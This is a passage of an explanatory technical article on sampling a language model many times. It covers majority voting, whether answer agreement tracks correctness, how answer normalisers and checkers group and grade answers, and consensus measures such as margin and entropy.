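# Agreement among a language model's sampled answers, and how well it tracks correctness

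## Why ask a language model the same question many times?

Agreement among sampled answers helps people judge how far to trust a language model when they don't have the right answer. They ask the model the same question twenty or fifty times, take the final answer from each reply, and count how many replies agree. Researchers use that count to choose an answer and to estimate how likely the answer is to be right. Choosing an answer this way works fairly well on many problems. Whether the count is a good estimate of correctness depends on the model, the question and how the count is used.

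### Where the variation comes from

Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, define a language model as a system that predicts the next word from the words before it by giving each candidate a probability. (The units are actually tokens, which are words or pieces of words.) In their example, the text so far is "So long and thanks for", and the model gives "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. To write text, a program draws one token at random according to those probabilities, appends it, and repeats with new probabilities for the longer text until it draws a token that marks the end. The probability of a whole response is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each conditional on everything before it. A model given a question therefore defines a probability distribution over every response it could write. A *sample* is one complete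 response drawn from that distribution, and K is the number of samples per question.

The temperature, τ, controls how much the draws vary. The network gives each token a raw score u, and the token's probability is exp(u/τ) divided by the sum of exp(u/τ) over the whole vocabulary. At τ = 1 the scores are unchanged, and lower values exaggerate the differences between them. In the four-word example, Jurafsky and Martin calculate that the probability of "all" rises from 0.44 to 0.59 at τ = 0.5 and to 0.95 at τ = 0.1, while at τ = 10 the four words are almost equally likely. When τ is set to 0, the program always takes the most probable token. This is called greedy decoding, and it gives the same text every time, apart from stray randomness in the computation.

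The effect of temperature on correctness varies from question to question. Orly, Shem-Ur and Oz (2026), in *One Temperature to Rule Them All?*, tested four models, typically drawing 1,500 samples per question at each of 16 to 38 temperatures. For nearly every question, the chance that a single sample is right followed one of two curves. If the greedy answer is right, the chance starts at 1 and falls as the temperature rises. When the greedy answer is wrong, it starts at 0, climbs to a peak and then falls as the output degrades into noise. One reason to sample is that many easy questions had a wrong greedy answer but peaked at a temperature just above zero, so a little randomness was enough to get them right.

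Users cannot always choose the temperature. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 no longer takes any sampling settings, according to the *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide* from OpenRouter, a company that resells access to models. Anyone who samples such a model gets whatever variation the provider has built in.

### Traces and final answers

On problems that take several steps, models usually write out some reasoning, called the *trace*, before they answer. In 2022, users had to get models to do this with chain-of-thought prompting, which means putting a few worked examples in the prompt for the model to imitate. Developers now train models to do it, using reinforcement learning on multi-step problems that have a clear right answer. Users can't always read the trace. According to Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5*, the model's thinking is always on, and the text of that thinking comes back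 empty by default. Methods that compare traces may not work on such a model, though methods that need only final answers still do.

Two traces can differ in every sentence and still end in the same answer. The probability of a final answer a is therefore the sum of the probabilities of all responses that end in it: p(a) = Σ p(r, a), summed over every possible trace r. The resulting distribution over answers is much simpler than the distribution over responses. *A Semantic-Sampling Framework for Evaluating Calibration in Open-Ended Question Answering* (2026) treats it as a categorical distribution, which is a finite list of answer classes, each with a probability. Differently worded versions of one answer share a class. There are far too many possible traces to compute the sum directly, so researchers estimate it by sampling. The class with the most samples is the *leading answer*, and the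 fraction of the K samples that fall in it is the *leading share*. Papers also call this fraction self-consistency, agreement or semantic confidence.

### Majority voting

The standard way to use this distribution is to replace the single greedy response with a vote, as Wang, Wei and colleagues at Google proposed in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2022). Their method samples a set of reasoning traces at a temperature above zero, keeps only the final answer from each, and returns the most frequent one. It needs no extra training and no second model to check the work.

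In one of their examples, Henry makes a 60-mile bike trip, stopping after 20 miles and again 15 miles before the end, and the problem is to find the distance between the stops. Google's PaLM-540B, decoding greedily, subtracted 20 from 60 but did not subtract the final 15 miles, and answered 40. One sampled trace computed 60 − 20 − 15 = 25. Another placed the second stop at mile 45 and subtracted 20, which also gives 25.

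The hypothesis behind the method is that different lines of correct reasoning tend to lead to the same answer, while mistakes tend to lead to different ones. With 40 samples per question, voting raised PaLM-540B's accuracy on grade-school word problems from 56.5% to 74.4%, and on a set of multiple-choice algebra problems from 35.8% to 48.3%. Wang and colleagues also tried weighting each vote by the probability the model assigned to the response, but on the word problems the best weighting reached 74.1%, no better than a plain count. They recommended starting with 5 or 10 samples, which brought most of the gain in most cases.

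The name "majority" is slightly misleading, since the winning answer needs only more votes than any other. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of a model that is right on only 30% of its samples. The correct answer still wins if the other 70% are spread over many different wrong answers. The result depends on the margin, which *Anytime-Valid PAC-Bayes Certificates for Adaptive Test-Time Scaling* (2026) defines as the probability of the correct answer minus that of the most probable wrong one. As samples are added, the chance that the vote is correct approaches 100% if the margin is positive and zero if it is negative, because voting removes random variation but not systematic error. The losses can outweigh the gains. *When Self-Consistency Hurts* (2026) reports that a small model did 3 percentage points worse on competition mathematics with voting than with greedy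 decoding.

*Decision Aggregation under Quantal Response* (2026) found that higher temperatures made single responses worse but improved votes among three or five responses. Some of that improvement is unavoidable, since the responses are all identical at temperature zero. Once the responses vary, the exact temperature may matter less. *Increasing LLM response trustworthiness using voting ensembles* (2025) found that changing the temperature altered individual responses but rarely the winning answer.

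PaLM-540B is long out of date, and voting adds less accuracy on problems that newer models nearly always solve. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, compared one sample with a vote of eight on a standard set of competition problems. The vote added 1.1 percentage points of accuracy for models in reasoning mode, which were already right about 95% of the time, and 3.5 points for models that answered without a reasoning stage. When a model is already right about 95% of the time, voting can add little, and it would be more useful to know which answers are wrong.

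### Reading the vote as confidence

In the 2022 paper, Wang and colleagues found that the percentage of samples agreeing with the winning answer correlated strongly with accuracy on the grade-school problems. They suggested treating low agreement as a sign that the model is unsure. Xia, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Uncertainty Estimation Methods on Large Language Models*, describe a family of methods that turn consistency between responses into a confidence score. A system can then give its answer when the score clears a threshold and reply "I do not know" when it doesn't. Other systems use the score to decide which questions should get more samples or a more expensive model.

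Using the count to measure confidence requires more than using it to choose an answer. Voting succeeds if the correct answer gets the most votes, but the leading answer's share works as a probability only if it matches the chance that the answer is correct. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, notes that it is well established that voting raises accuracy, but that there has been much less systematic study of how reliably agreement measures confidence.

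A made-up test of ten questions shows how far apart these can be. Suppose each vote uses 40 samples and the model behaves as follows.

| Questions | Chance that one sample is correct | Wrong answers | Typical leading share | How often the vote is correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight | 0.4 | Six, with probability 0.1 each | About 0.4 | About 99% |
| Two | 0.1 | One, with probability 0.9 | About 0.9 | Practically never |

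Voting raises accuracy on the test from an average of 34% for a single sample to nearly 80%. But the leading share is a misleading estimate of the chance that an answer is right, since answers with a share of 0.4 are almost always right and answers with a share of 0.9 are wrong. The example is deliberately extreme. In practice a higher share usually does go with a better chance of being right, but voting doesn't guarantee this. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) makes the related point that accuracy depends only on which answer class is the most probable, so a model can get every question right and still have badly misleading confidence.

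Real models can also give the same wrong answer in most samples, which is the dangerous case in the table. Ding analysed runs with 50 samples per question on a set of graduate-level science questions. For OpenAI's gpt-4.1, a 2025 model, the most common answer made up 89% of the samples on average and was correct 48% of the time.

The share also depends on the sampling temperature, which changes how much the samples vary. Wang and colleagues sampled at temperatures of 0.5 and 0.7, Althoubi at 0.6 and Ding at 1.0, so a share of 0.8 in one of these studies may not mean the same as 0.8 in another, even for the same model and question.

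A *consensus measure* is any number computed from the answer counts that expresses how concentrated they are, and the leading share is the simplest. *Reasoning stability* is how similar the traces are across samples, or how little the answer changes as a trace proceeds or its prompt is altered. *Calibration* means that answers with a score of, say, 0.7 are right 70% of the time. *A Reference-Free Score for Detecting Silent Reasoning Failures in Large Language Models* (Shukla, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) defines consensus and stability separately because samples can agree on an answer while their explanations differ or even contradict each other. In the example of Henry's bike trip, the explanations differ harmlessly, since both routes to 25 are sound. If two traces reached 25 through incompatible claims about where the stops were, at least one of them would have to contain an error.

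### The problem sets

To find out whether agreement tracks correctness, researchers need questions with known answers. Five sets recur.

| Problem set | Subject and difficulty | Form of the answer |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Grade-school word problems, the easiest of the five | A number |
| MATH-500 | 500 problems of competition mathematics | A number or expression, with no options to choose from |
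| AIME | Harder competition mathematics, from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination | A whole number from 0 to 999 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 198 graduate-level science questions | One of four options |
| MMLU-Pro | Questions from many academic subjects, in a harder revision of the older MMLU test | One of ten options |

The form of the answer affects both how to interpret agreement and how easy it is to measure. GPQA-Diamond questions have four options, so the most common answer always gets at least a quarter of the samples, even if the model guesses blindly. On AIME, blind guesses would hardly ever match. Agreement among half the samples is therefore weaker evidence on GPQA-Diamond than on AIME. Option letters and whole numbers are easy to compare, but a MATH-500 answer may be a fraction in one sample and the equivalent decimal in another, and a program that compares the raw text will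 count them as different answers.

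## When do two sampled answers count as the same answer?

A program called the *normaliser* extracts a final answer from each sample and groups answers it treats as equivalent into one answer class. Every measure of agreement starts from these classes, so two researchers with the same samples but different normalisers can report different levels of agreement.

Suppose a model answers a probability question ten times, and the correct answer is 1/2. The final answers come out as follows. (The backslashes belong to LaTeX, the typesetting notation in which models usually write mathematics.)

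| Sample | Final answer as written | What the normaliser has to do | Answer class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | Nothing | 1/2 |
| 2 | 0.5 | Turn the decimal into a fraction | 1/2 |
| 3 | `\frac{1}{2}` | Read the LaTeX fraction | 1/2 |
| 4 | `\frac12` | Restore the missing braces, then read the fraction | 1/2 |
| 5 | 50% | Divide by 100 | 1/2 |
| 6 | 1/2. | Remove the full stop | 1/2 |
| 7 | 2/3 | Nothing | 2/3 |
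| 8 | 0.667 | Recognise a rounded 2/3 | 2/3 |
| 9 | 1/3 | Nothing | 1/3 |
| 10 | Text stops before an answer | Nothing it can do | None |

No two of these match as raw strings, so the model seems to have no preferred answer. After normalisation, the counts are 6, 2 and 1, plus one *unparsed* sample, in which the normaliser found no answer. The leading answer, 1/2, has a share of 0.6.

### From a response to an answer class

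The normaliser first has to find the final answer. The model is often prompted to put it in a LaTeX box or after a delimiter such as ####, which GSM8K uses. If the marker is missing, the normaliser needs a cruder rule. *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* (Xin, 2026) used the last boxed expression, or if there was none, the phrase "answer is" or the last non-empty line. *Measuring Reasoning Quality in LLMs* (Şenol, Agrawal and Liu, 2026) used the value after the delimiter if there was one, and otherwise the last number in the response.

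The last-number rule can extract the wrong number. If a sample for Henry's bike trip ended with "the stops are 25 miles apart on a 60-mile trip", the rule would extract 60 instead of 25. Option letters can also be misread, because a capital A may be the first word of a sentence. Şenol and colleagues therefore accept a letter only where the wording marks it as the answer, such as right after "answer is".

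Changing only how answers are extracted can change scores substantially. *Tulu 3* (2024), the Allen Institute for AI's report on a family of open models, found that on MATH, the larger set from which MATH-500 comes, models often ignored the answer format shown in the prompt's worked examples. The developers had been extracting only answers in the format used by Minerva, an earlier mathematics model. They added two more rules, one for the last bracketed answer and one for the text between the last two dollar signs, which mark mathematics in LaTeX. This sometimes raised scores by up to 10 points.

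Some recent benchmarks use a language model to extract answers when pattern matching fails. *JFinBench* (2026), a set of questions from Japanese financial certification exams, does this for malformed multiple-choice answers. A response can also name several candidates. Under the grading rules of *SimpleQA Verified* (2025), a benchmark of short factual questions, the question then counts as not attempted unless the response commits to one candidate as the most likely.

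Next the normaliser strips spaces, line breaks and closing punctuation from the string. It also unifies LaTeX commands such as `\dfrac` and `\frac`, which differ only in the printed size of the fraction. Common software gets this cleaning wrong. Xin (2026), in *Where the Verifier Fails*, audited several checkers, which are programs that compare a model's answer with a reference answer. Two of them, both configurations of Hugging Face's Math-Verify library, accepted `\frac{1}{2}` as equal to itself but rejected it with a full stop at the end.

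Equivalent answers can also differ in their units, or in whether they are written as percentages, fractions or decimals. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives the examples of "3 hours" and "180 minutes", and of π/4 and 45° in a question that asks for an angle. A program given only the two strings, without the question, cannot determine that the second pair is equivalent. On 20 test answers with a percent sign, one of Xin's two Math-Verify configurations accepted every answer and the other accepted none.

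Two answers may still look different after cleaning but be equal. Huang and colleagues found that a rule-based checker rejected n(n−1)(n−2)(n−3)/24 when the reference used the symbol for the number of ways to choose 4 things from n, which is the same quantity. A numerical test evaluates both expressions and checks whether the values are close enough. A symbolic test uses algebra software such as SymPy to check whether the difference between them simplifies to zero. One checker in Xin's audit tried exact string matching, then a numerical test with a relative tolerance of 10⁻⁴, then SymPy. A relative tolerance is a fraction of the answer's size, so it allows bigger errors in bigger answers. This checker rejected every off-by-one answer when the reference was below 10,000 and accepted every one it judged when the reference was 10,000 or more. The fault cannot affect AIME answers, which are at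 most 999, but it could affect a counting problem with a large answer.

The last step is to assign each answer to a class. The normaliser can rewrite each answer in a canonical form, such as a fraction in lowest terms, and group identical forms. This works well for whole numbers, fractions and option letters. Algebraic expressions and intervals have no convenient canonical form, so the program has to compare answers in pairs, typically by testing each new answer against one member of every existing class.

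### Should 50% and 0.667 merge?

Whether 50% counts as the same answer as 0.5 or 1/2 depends on the question. If the question asks for a probability, all three are the same number and should be merged. If it asks by what percentage a price rose, 0.5 may mean half a percent, while a bare 50 probably means 50%. A normaliser that doesn't use the question will get one of these cases wrong. In the example, keeping 50% separate would lower the leading share from 0.6 to 0.5.

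The answer 0.667 is not equal to 2/3, so a strict grader on an exact mathematics problem could reasonably reject it. But it is almost certainly 2/3 rounded, so merging the two answers seems right when measuring agreement. They differ by about 0.0003, or 0.0005 as a fraction of 2/3. Either way, the difference is within the 10⁻³ tolerance that Şenol and colleagues use but outside the 10⁻⁴ tolerance of the checker that Xin audited.

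*SimpleQA Verified* includes an accepted range in each numerical reference answer instead of using a general rounding rule. The range is typically 1% either way for quantities between 51 and 10,000 where slight variation is acceptable, and 5% for very large ones. This works for grading because the range is centred on a known answer. Tolerances are a problem when comparing sampled answers with each other, because there is no known answer to centre the range on.

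Equality within a tolerance is not transitive, so A can match B and B can match C even though A does not match C. With a tolerance of 0.001, for example, 0.6668 matches both 0.6660 and 0.6676, since it is 0.0008 from each, but those two are 0.0016 apart and don't match each other. If the program compares every answer with the first member of a class, the result therefore depends on the order of the samples. All three answers join one class if 0.6668 comes first, but 0.6676 ends up alone if 0.6660 comes first.

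If all answers linked by a chain of matches are merged, the groups no longer depend on the order of the answers, but a long chain can join answers that are far apart. Rounding every answer to three decimals also puts each answer in exactly one group, and it groups 2/3 with 0.667. However, it separates close answers on either side of a rounding boundary, such as 0.66649 and 0.66651. Rounding is probably the best compromise for most short numerical answers, but exact equality is better for whole numbers.

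### Samples without an answer

Dropping the unparsed sample from the example raises the leading share from 6/10 to 6/9, or 0.67. Neither figure is clearly right, because the share would have been 0.7 if the tenth sample had finished with the leading answer and 0.6 if it had finished with any other.

Treating "no answer" as a separate class leaves the share at 0.6 here, but it can badly distort the share when many samples are incomplete. If five of ten responses stop early and the other five disagree with one another, "no answer" becomes the leading answer with a share of 0.5, even though the incomplete responses might have ended in five different answers. It is safer to count incomplete samples in the total but not as matches for one another.

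Şenol and colleagues count unparsed samples as wrong. In the example, this gives a single-sample accuracy of 0.6, while dropping the unparsed sample would give 0.67. This grading decision doesn't determine how to compute the share. If a researcher counts unparsed samples as wrong but drops them from the vote, accuracy and agreement are computed over different sets of samples.

Missing answers don't occur at random. Şenol and colleagues found that a 256-token limit systematically cut off Google's Gemini-2.5-Flash before it answered, because its internal reasoning used up the tokens. They raised the limit to 1,024 for that model. If harder questions lead to longer reasoning, dropping the incomplete samples means that the share of matching answers is calculated only from the shorter responses.

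On multiple-choice tests, models also sometimes give complete responses that match none of the options. Althoubi found that one model produced 20 distinct answers on a test with four options. After he excluded the responses that his grader could not map to an option, four distinct answers remained. The 16 extra classes had made the model's answers look more scattered than they were. This can skew comparisons between models, since some produce many more unusable responses than others. Althoubi therefore reports the rate of usable answers beside every accuracy figure, which seems sensible for agreement scores too.

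### Free text

Algebra can't show whether two answers in ordinary language are equivalent. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* gives the example of a model that may name the capital of France as "Paris", "It's Paris" or "The capital of France is Paris". The paper credits Kuhn and colleagues (2023) with the idea of counting answers with the same meaning as one, and says that Farquhar and colleagues (2024) extended and popularised this approach.

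One way to group answers by meaning is to test for two-way entailment. A statement entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is. The program attaches the question to each answer, because "Paris" alone states nothing, and asks a language model whether each answer entails the other. It groups the two answers together only if both entailments hold. A one-way test could put "Paris", "Rouen" and "a city on the Seine" in the same group, because each of the first two entails the third. The model's judgments may not be transitive, even though sameness of meaning is, so the order of comparison can matter here as it does with tolerances.

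*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* uses a strong second model to extract a short canonical answer from each response. This step needs no pairwise tests because the second model handles each response separately. However, the second model may write one answer in two ways, such as a full name and its initials, or correct a mistake that it should have copied.

A third option is to ask a model whether two answers are equivalent. *JFinBench* grades short answers this way, accepting mathematically or legally equivalent phrasings. Regrading with Claude Opus 5.5 in place of GPT-5.1 gave closely matching scores, which suggests that the choice between these two strong judges matters little for this task. However, the judges were comparing each answer with a key, which is easier than grouping forty sampled answers by equivalence.

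### The general form

All these procedures fit one definition, which *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* writes as a function B. B takes a prompt x and a response z and returns one of a finite list of classes. As before, the probability of a class is the total probability of the responses in it.

Because B takes the prompt as well as the response, it can merge 50% with 1/2 for one question and keep them apart for another. B also assigns each response to exactly one class, so a tolerance cannot serve as B unless a further rule, such as rounding, converts it into classes. The theory allows any B, even an arbitrary one like "the first letter of the response". A model may be calibrated under one B and not under another, so a statement such as "the model agrees with itself 60% of the time" is incomplete without the B used to measure it.

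Grading fits the same scheme. If y is the reference answer, a response counts as correct when B(x, z) = B(x, y). (Questions with several correct answers need more than this, because right answers can then differ in substance.)

### False splits and false merges

A *false split* puts equivalent answers into different classes and lowers consensus, while a *false merge* puts different answers into one class and raises it. Either error can also change which answer wins the vote. For example, if four correct answers are split into two pairs, three identical wrong answers win.

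Şenol and colleagues found and corrected a fault of each type in their own software. Their grader had accepted some responses because the reference answer appeared somewhere in the text, so a reference of 5 matched "25" and the option D matched the first letter of "drastic". This inflated accuracy, especially on the multiple-choice and yes/no questions. Their consistency score had compared the full text of the responses, so it treated "The answer is 30." and "5 × 6 = 30" as a disagreement and fell almost to zero for any model that varied its wording.

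Most available error rates measure how often checking software fails to match a sampled answer with an equivalent reference answer. They are only indirect evidence of how often software fails to match two equivalent samples. That failure is probably rarer, because two samples from one model are more likely to share a format than a sample and a reference answer are.

Huang and colleagues took 1,000 questions from each of four mathematics datasets and collected responses from several models. GPT-4o judged whether each response matched the reference answer, and its labels agreed closely with those of two human annotators on 1,000 examples. On the responses of one strong open model, three popular rule-based checkers had a precision of about 0.99 or higher, so nearly every answer they accepted was correct. Their recall, the fraction of correct answers they accepted, averaged 0.86, 0.92 and 0.93.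 On general science questions, recall was only 0.35 to 0.58. Rule-based checkers therefore make many false splits and few false merges. Recall was also lower for stronger models, because they solve harder problems whose answers are harder to match.

Xu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *TinyV*, generated four responses to each of more than 250,000 problems and kept the 226,000 responses that had a boxed answer but failed a rule-based checker. Two language models agreed that 38.5% of these were correct, and a manual check of 200 such cases found one error. This figure is compatible with a recall of 0.93. If a model gets 900 of 1,000 questions right, a checker with that recall rejects 63 correct answers along with the 100 wrong ones, so 39% of its rejections are mistakes.

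Xu and colleagues sorted the wrongly rejected answers into seven classes with 31 subcategories. The most common cause was ordinary language in the response or the reference. Formatting, such as missing spaces, came second. Notation came third, as when one answer is written as an interval and the other as an inequality.

Punctuation and spacing matter far more in Xin's audit. Xin rewrote 4,990 reference answers in ways that could not change their mathematical value, then ran four checkers on the results. Acceptance rates ranged from 53.8% to 95.2% on the forms each checker is meant to handle. Whitespace and punctuation caused 93.0% of the failures for Math-Verify's default configuration. The results differ from those in *TinyV* at least partly because Xin chose the rewrites, while Xu and colleagues used real responses. Models add stray punctuation less often than Xin's rewrites do, so the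 audit shows what can break a checker but not how often checkers fail in use.

The audit also separated rejections from crashes. The checker with SymPy returned a verdict on only 87.3% of the rewrites, but every verdict was correct. If a grouping program treats a crash as "not equal", it wrongly puts two equivalent answers in separate groups.

No matching rule is best for every form of answer. In the study of sampled groups, Xin compared several rules with human labels on 5,556 responses, chosen to include many disputed cases. For answers with a unit written in LaTeX, exact string matching agreed with the human labels 60.3% of the time and numerical comparison 100%. For answers with a trailing full stop, exact matching was better, agreeing 83.8% of the time, compared with 75.0% for numerical comparison.

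*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, October 2026), a synthesis of 58 studies, collects many of these numbers. They are easy to misread side by side because each has a different denominator.

| Figure in the synthesis | Original | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Recall of 0.86 to 0.93 | Huang and colleagues | Correct mathematics answers that a checker accepted, averaged over four datasets |
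| 38.5% | Xu and colleagues | Rejected answers that were correct |
| 53.8% to 95.2% | Xin, audit of checkers | Equivalent rewrites that a checker accepted, in forms it claims to handle |
| 49.9% | Xin, audit of checkers | Rewrites on which two configurations of Math-Verify disagreed, including forms that one of them does not claim to handle |
| Up to 10 points | *Tulu 3* | Largest gain in MATH score from adding extraction rules |
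| 0.53 | Xin, study of sampled groups | Correlation between checker errors on eight samples for the same question |

Gupta and Joshi also cite Cai and colleagues, who found that a rule-based checker produced 10.4% false negatives and no false positives on MATH-500. This is in line with the recall Huang and colleagues measured.

### When one rule both groups and grades

Researchers often use the same normaliser to group the samples and to grade them, so its mistakes affect both agreement and measured accuracy. Suppose the normaliser in the ten-sample example cannot parse LaTeX fractions or percentages. Three correct answers leave the leading class, so its share falls from 0.6 to 0.3. The grader marks the same three answers wrong, so single-sample accuracy falls by the same amount. Over many questions, errors like this make low agreement go with low accuracy even where the model was consistent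 and right. Wrongly merging an incorrect answer with the correct one raises both numbers. Both kinds of error make agreement look like a better predictor of correctness than it is.

This may have happened to some extent in Şenol and colleagues' work. After they switched to one normaliser for both scores, consistency and correctness had a correlation of 0.928 across 28 combinations of model and benchmark. Much of that correlation is presumably real, since models that know an answer tend to repeat it, but we can't tell how much from the figure alone. Althoubi grades by exact match after normalisation to avoid a similar effect with length. If a grader makes more mistakes on long responses, a confidence score based on length will seem to predict correctness better than it does, because it also predicts the grader's mistakes.

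A shared rule can also make a model look confidently wrong. If all ten samples end in `\frac{1}{2}.` with the full stop, they agree perfectly, and a checker that mishandles the full stop marks all ten wrong. More samples do not help, because they are likely to have the same format. Xin studied nearly 25,000 groups of eight responses from a small Qwen model and found that checker errors within a group had a correlation of 0.53. By Xin's estimate, eight responses with that correlation are equivalent to only about 1.7 independent ones. Some of the correlation may come from question difficulty, which the study did not separate from format.

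The obvious remedy is to group answers with one procedure and grade them with another. Huang and colleagues tested a grader that applies rules first and consults a language model only about the answers that the rules reject. For most of the judge models they tried, this raised recall by a few points and lowered precision slightly. The judge model needs some care, because one small judge accepted empty symbols, such as a lone brace, as correct 44.4% of the time. It also makes sense to read by hand the questions where nearly all samples agree but the grader marks them wrong, because a single formatting fault can make the grader reject a correct answer that every sample gave.

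## How is consensus computed from the answer counts?

The ten samples for the probability question formed answer classes of 6, 2 and 1, with one sample unparsed. Here the unparsed sample gets its own class, so the counts are 6, 2, 1 and 1. Venkat and Anjali (2026) also put each failed sample in a separate class in *Does a Governed Confidence Score Know When a Text-to-SQL Answer Is Right?*, their study of systems in which a model answers a question by writing a database query.

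In the formulas below, m is the number of classes, n₁ is the largest count, n₂ the second largest, and so on. The share of class i is pᵢ = nᵢ/K.

### The leading answer and its rivals

The leading share is n₁/K, or 0.6 in the example. Some papers call it sampling repetition, according to Xia and colleagues. It doesn't depend on how the remaining samples are distributed, so it is the same whether the other four samples agree on one other answer or all differ.

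The *margin* is (n₁ − n₂)/K, which is 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4 here. Lyu, Shridhar and colleagues (2024) call it the first-second distance in *Calibrating Large Language Models with Sample Consistency*. *Black-Box Reliability Certification for AI Agents via Self-Consistency Sampling and Conformal Calibration* (2026) also computes a margin from the ranked counts, along with a measure of consensus strength. The margin here compares the two most common answers, so calculating it doesn't require knowing the correct answer, unlike the margin used to analyse majority voting. It leaves out the counts below second place and the combined total of the top two, so counts of 7 and 3 also give 0.4.

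The 2025 conference version of Lyu and colleagues' paper gives an example with ten possible answers, where the leading answer has 50% of the samples in each of two cases. In the first case, another answer has 49% and the other eight share the last 1%. In the second, the other nine answers split the remaining 50% equally. The leading share is the same in both cases, but the margin over the second-place answer is 0.01 in the first and 0.44 in the second.

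Wang, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Consistency Boosts Calibration for Math Reasoning*, propose two more measures. One, based on the number of classes, is 1 − m/K, which here is 1 − 4/10 = 0.6. It ignores the size of the classes, so counts of 3, 3, 2 and 2 also give 0.6. It also never reaches 1, since ten identical answers give 0.9. On multiple-choice questions it can vary only slightly. With 16 samples, the paper's default, a question with four options can't score below 0.75.

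Their other measure is the product of the leading answer's pairwise win rates. The win rate against each rival is n₁/(n₁ + nⱼ), the leading answer's share of the samples that gave one of those two answers. In the example, the product is 6/8 × 6/7 × 6/7, or about 0.55. Wang, Song and colleagues wanted a measure that responds when the top answers have similar counts. This one does, but a tie only halves the score, and several weak rivals can lower it further. In Lyu and colleagues' example, the product is 0.50 for the near tie and 0.39 for the scattered rivals, so it ranks the two cases in the opposite order from the margin.

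The *match probability* is the chance that two different samples, picked at random from the K, gave the same answer. There are 10 × 9 = 90 ordered ways to pick two samples. Of these, 6 × 5 = 30 pick two of the six matching answers and 2 pick both answers in the pair, so the match probability is 32/90, or about 0.36.

*Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) uses a related measure, 1 − Σpᵢ², to compare a model's answers to paraphrases of a question. This is the chance that two randomly picked samples have different answers when the same sample can be picked twice. The chance of a match, Σpᵢ², is 0.42 in the example. It is 0.36 when the same sample can't be picked twice, because a sample always matches itself. The gap shrinks as K grows. Both versions use all the classes, but rare answers have little effect because the shares are squared. Neither version depends on whether the matching answers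 are right, and a separate measure covers matches among wrong answers only.

### Entropy

Entropy measures how unpredictable the next sampled answer would be if it came from the same distribution. An answer with share p has a "surprise" of −ln p, which is larger for rarer answers, and entropy is the average surprise:

H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

In the example, the surprises are 0.51 for the leading answer, 1.61 for the second and 2.30 for each of the two answers that appear once. Weighting them by their shares gives 0.6 × 0.51 + 0.2 × 1.61 + 2 × 0.1 × 2.30, or about 1.09 nats, the unit of entropy for natural logarithms. Entropy is zero when all the answers are the same and reaches its maximum, ln K, when they all differ. Unlike most of the other measures, it goes down as agreement goes up.

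*Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) describes consistency and entropy as monotonically related, so that high consistency implies low entropy. When consistency is measured by the leading share, this is true for five samples, where any split with a higher share has a lower entropy. It is not always true for six samples, since counts of 4, 1 and 1 have a higher leading share than counts of 3 and 3 (0.67 against 0.50) but also a higher entropy (0.87 against 0.69).

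Such reversals may be rare in practice. *Entropy trajectory shape predicts LLM reasoning reliability* (2026) checked whether entropy fell steadily and whether the leading share rose steadily over the steps of 300 chains of reasoning. The two results differed for only two chains, in which the leading share and the entropy rose together.

The measures are easier to compare when each is converted into an *effective number of answers*, the number of equally common answers that would produce the same value. For the counts 6, 2, 1 and 1, this is 1/0.6 = 1.7 by the leading share, 1/0.42 = 2.4 by the match probability with repeats allowed, e^1.09 = 3.0 by entropy, and 4 by the class count. The results differ because the measures give rare answers different weight. The leading share doesn't depend on how the remaining samples are split among other answers, while the class count treats an answer that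 came up once the same as one that came up six times.

Entropy also doesn't depend on which answer the user sees. Venkat and Anjali's system draws five samples and always shows the first. If four samples agree and one differs, the entropy is 0.50 nats whether the first sample is one of the four or the odd one out. Venkat and Anjali therefore suggest using the share of samples that match the shown answer, which is 0.8 in the first case and 0.2 in the second. They found that the difference seldom mattered in practice. It disappears when a system shows the majority-vote winner, because the shown answer then always has the largest share.

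### Entropy over meanings and entropy over tokens

For free-text answers, the classes are groups of responses with the same meaning, and the entropy over them is called *semantic entropy*. *Semantic Uncertainty* (Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, 2023) introduced the term. In one of its examples, a model asked for the capital of France answers "Paris" with probability 0.5, "It's Paris" with probability 0.4 and "London" with probability 0.1. The entropy over the three strings is 0.94. Merging the first two leaves probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and the entropy falls to 0.33.

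Entropy over tokens instead measures how spread out the model's probabilities for the next token are. It can be high even when the model almost always gives Paris as the answer, because the response could start with either "Paris" or "It's". Some methods average this entropy over the tokens of a response or take the highest value.

Other methods compute entropy over whole responses, which also counts differences in wording as uncertainty. Longer responses are usually less probable, so they tend to add more to the entropy. A common correction averages the tokens' log-probabilities instead of adding them. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, use this correction but note that it has little theoretical justification.

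Semantic entropy can also use token probabilities. The original version adds up the probabilities of the sampled responses in each class. Farquhar and colleagues could not do this for GPT-4 because its token probabilities were not available at the time. They instead used *discrete semantic entropy*, which estimates the probability of a class as its share of the samples. This is the calculation that gave 1.09 nats above. In their experiments with other models, it worked about as well as the version with token probabilities.

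Papers that report "semantic entropy" don't all use the same formula. Kuhn and colleagues estimated it by averaging −ln p over the classes found, where p is a class's probability, counting each class once. Farquhar and colleagues weighted each class by its probability, as the definition of entropy requires. If the samples include both Paris (p = 0.9) and London (p = 0.1), the first formula gives (0.11 + 2.30)/2, or about 1.20, and the second gives 0.33.

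False splits raise the entropy. In an example from Farquhar and colleagues, a model was asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service. Some responses gave the full date, 1 October 1998, and others gave only the year. The program put them in separate classes, which made the semantic entropy misleadingly high.

### Dividing by the number of observed answers

Researchers often rescale entropy so that 0 means no agreement and 1 means complete agreement. Lyu and colleagues use

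C = 1 − H/ln m

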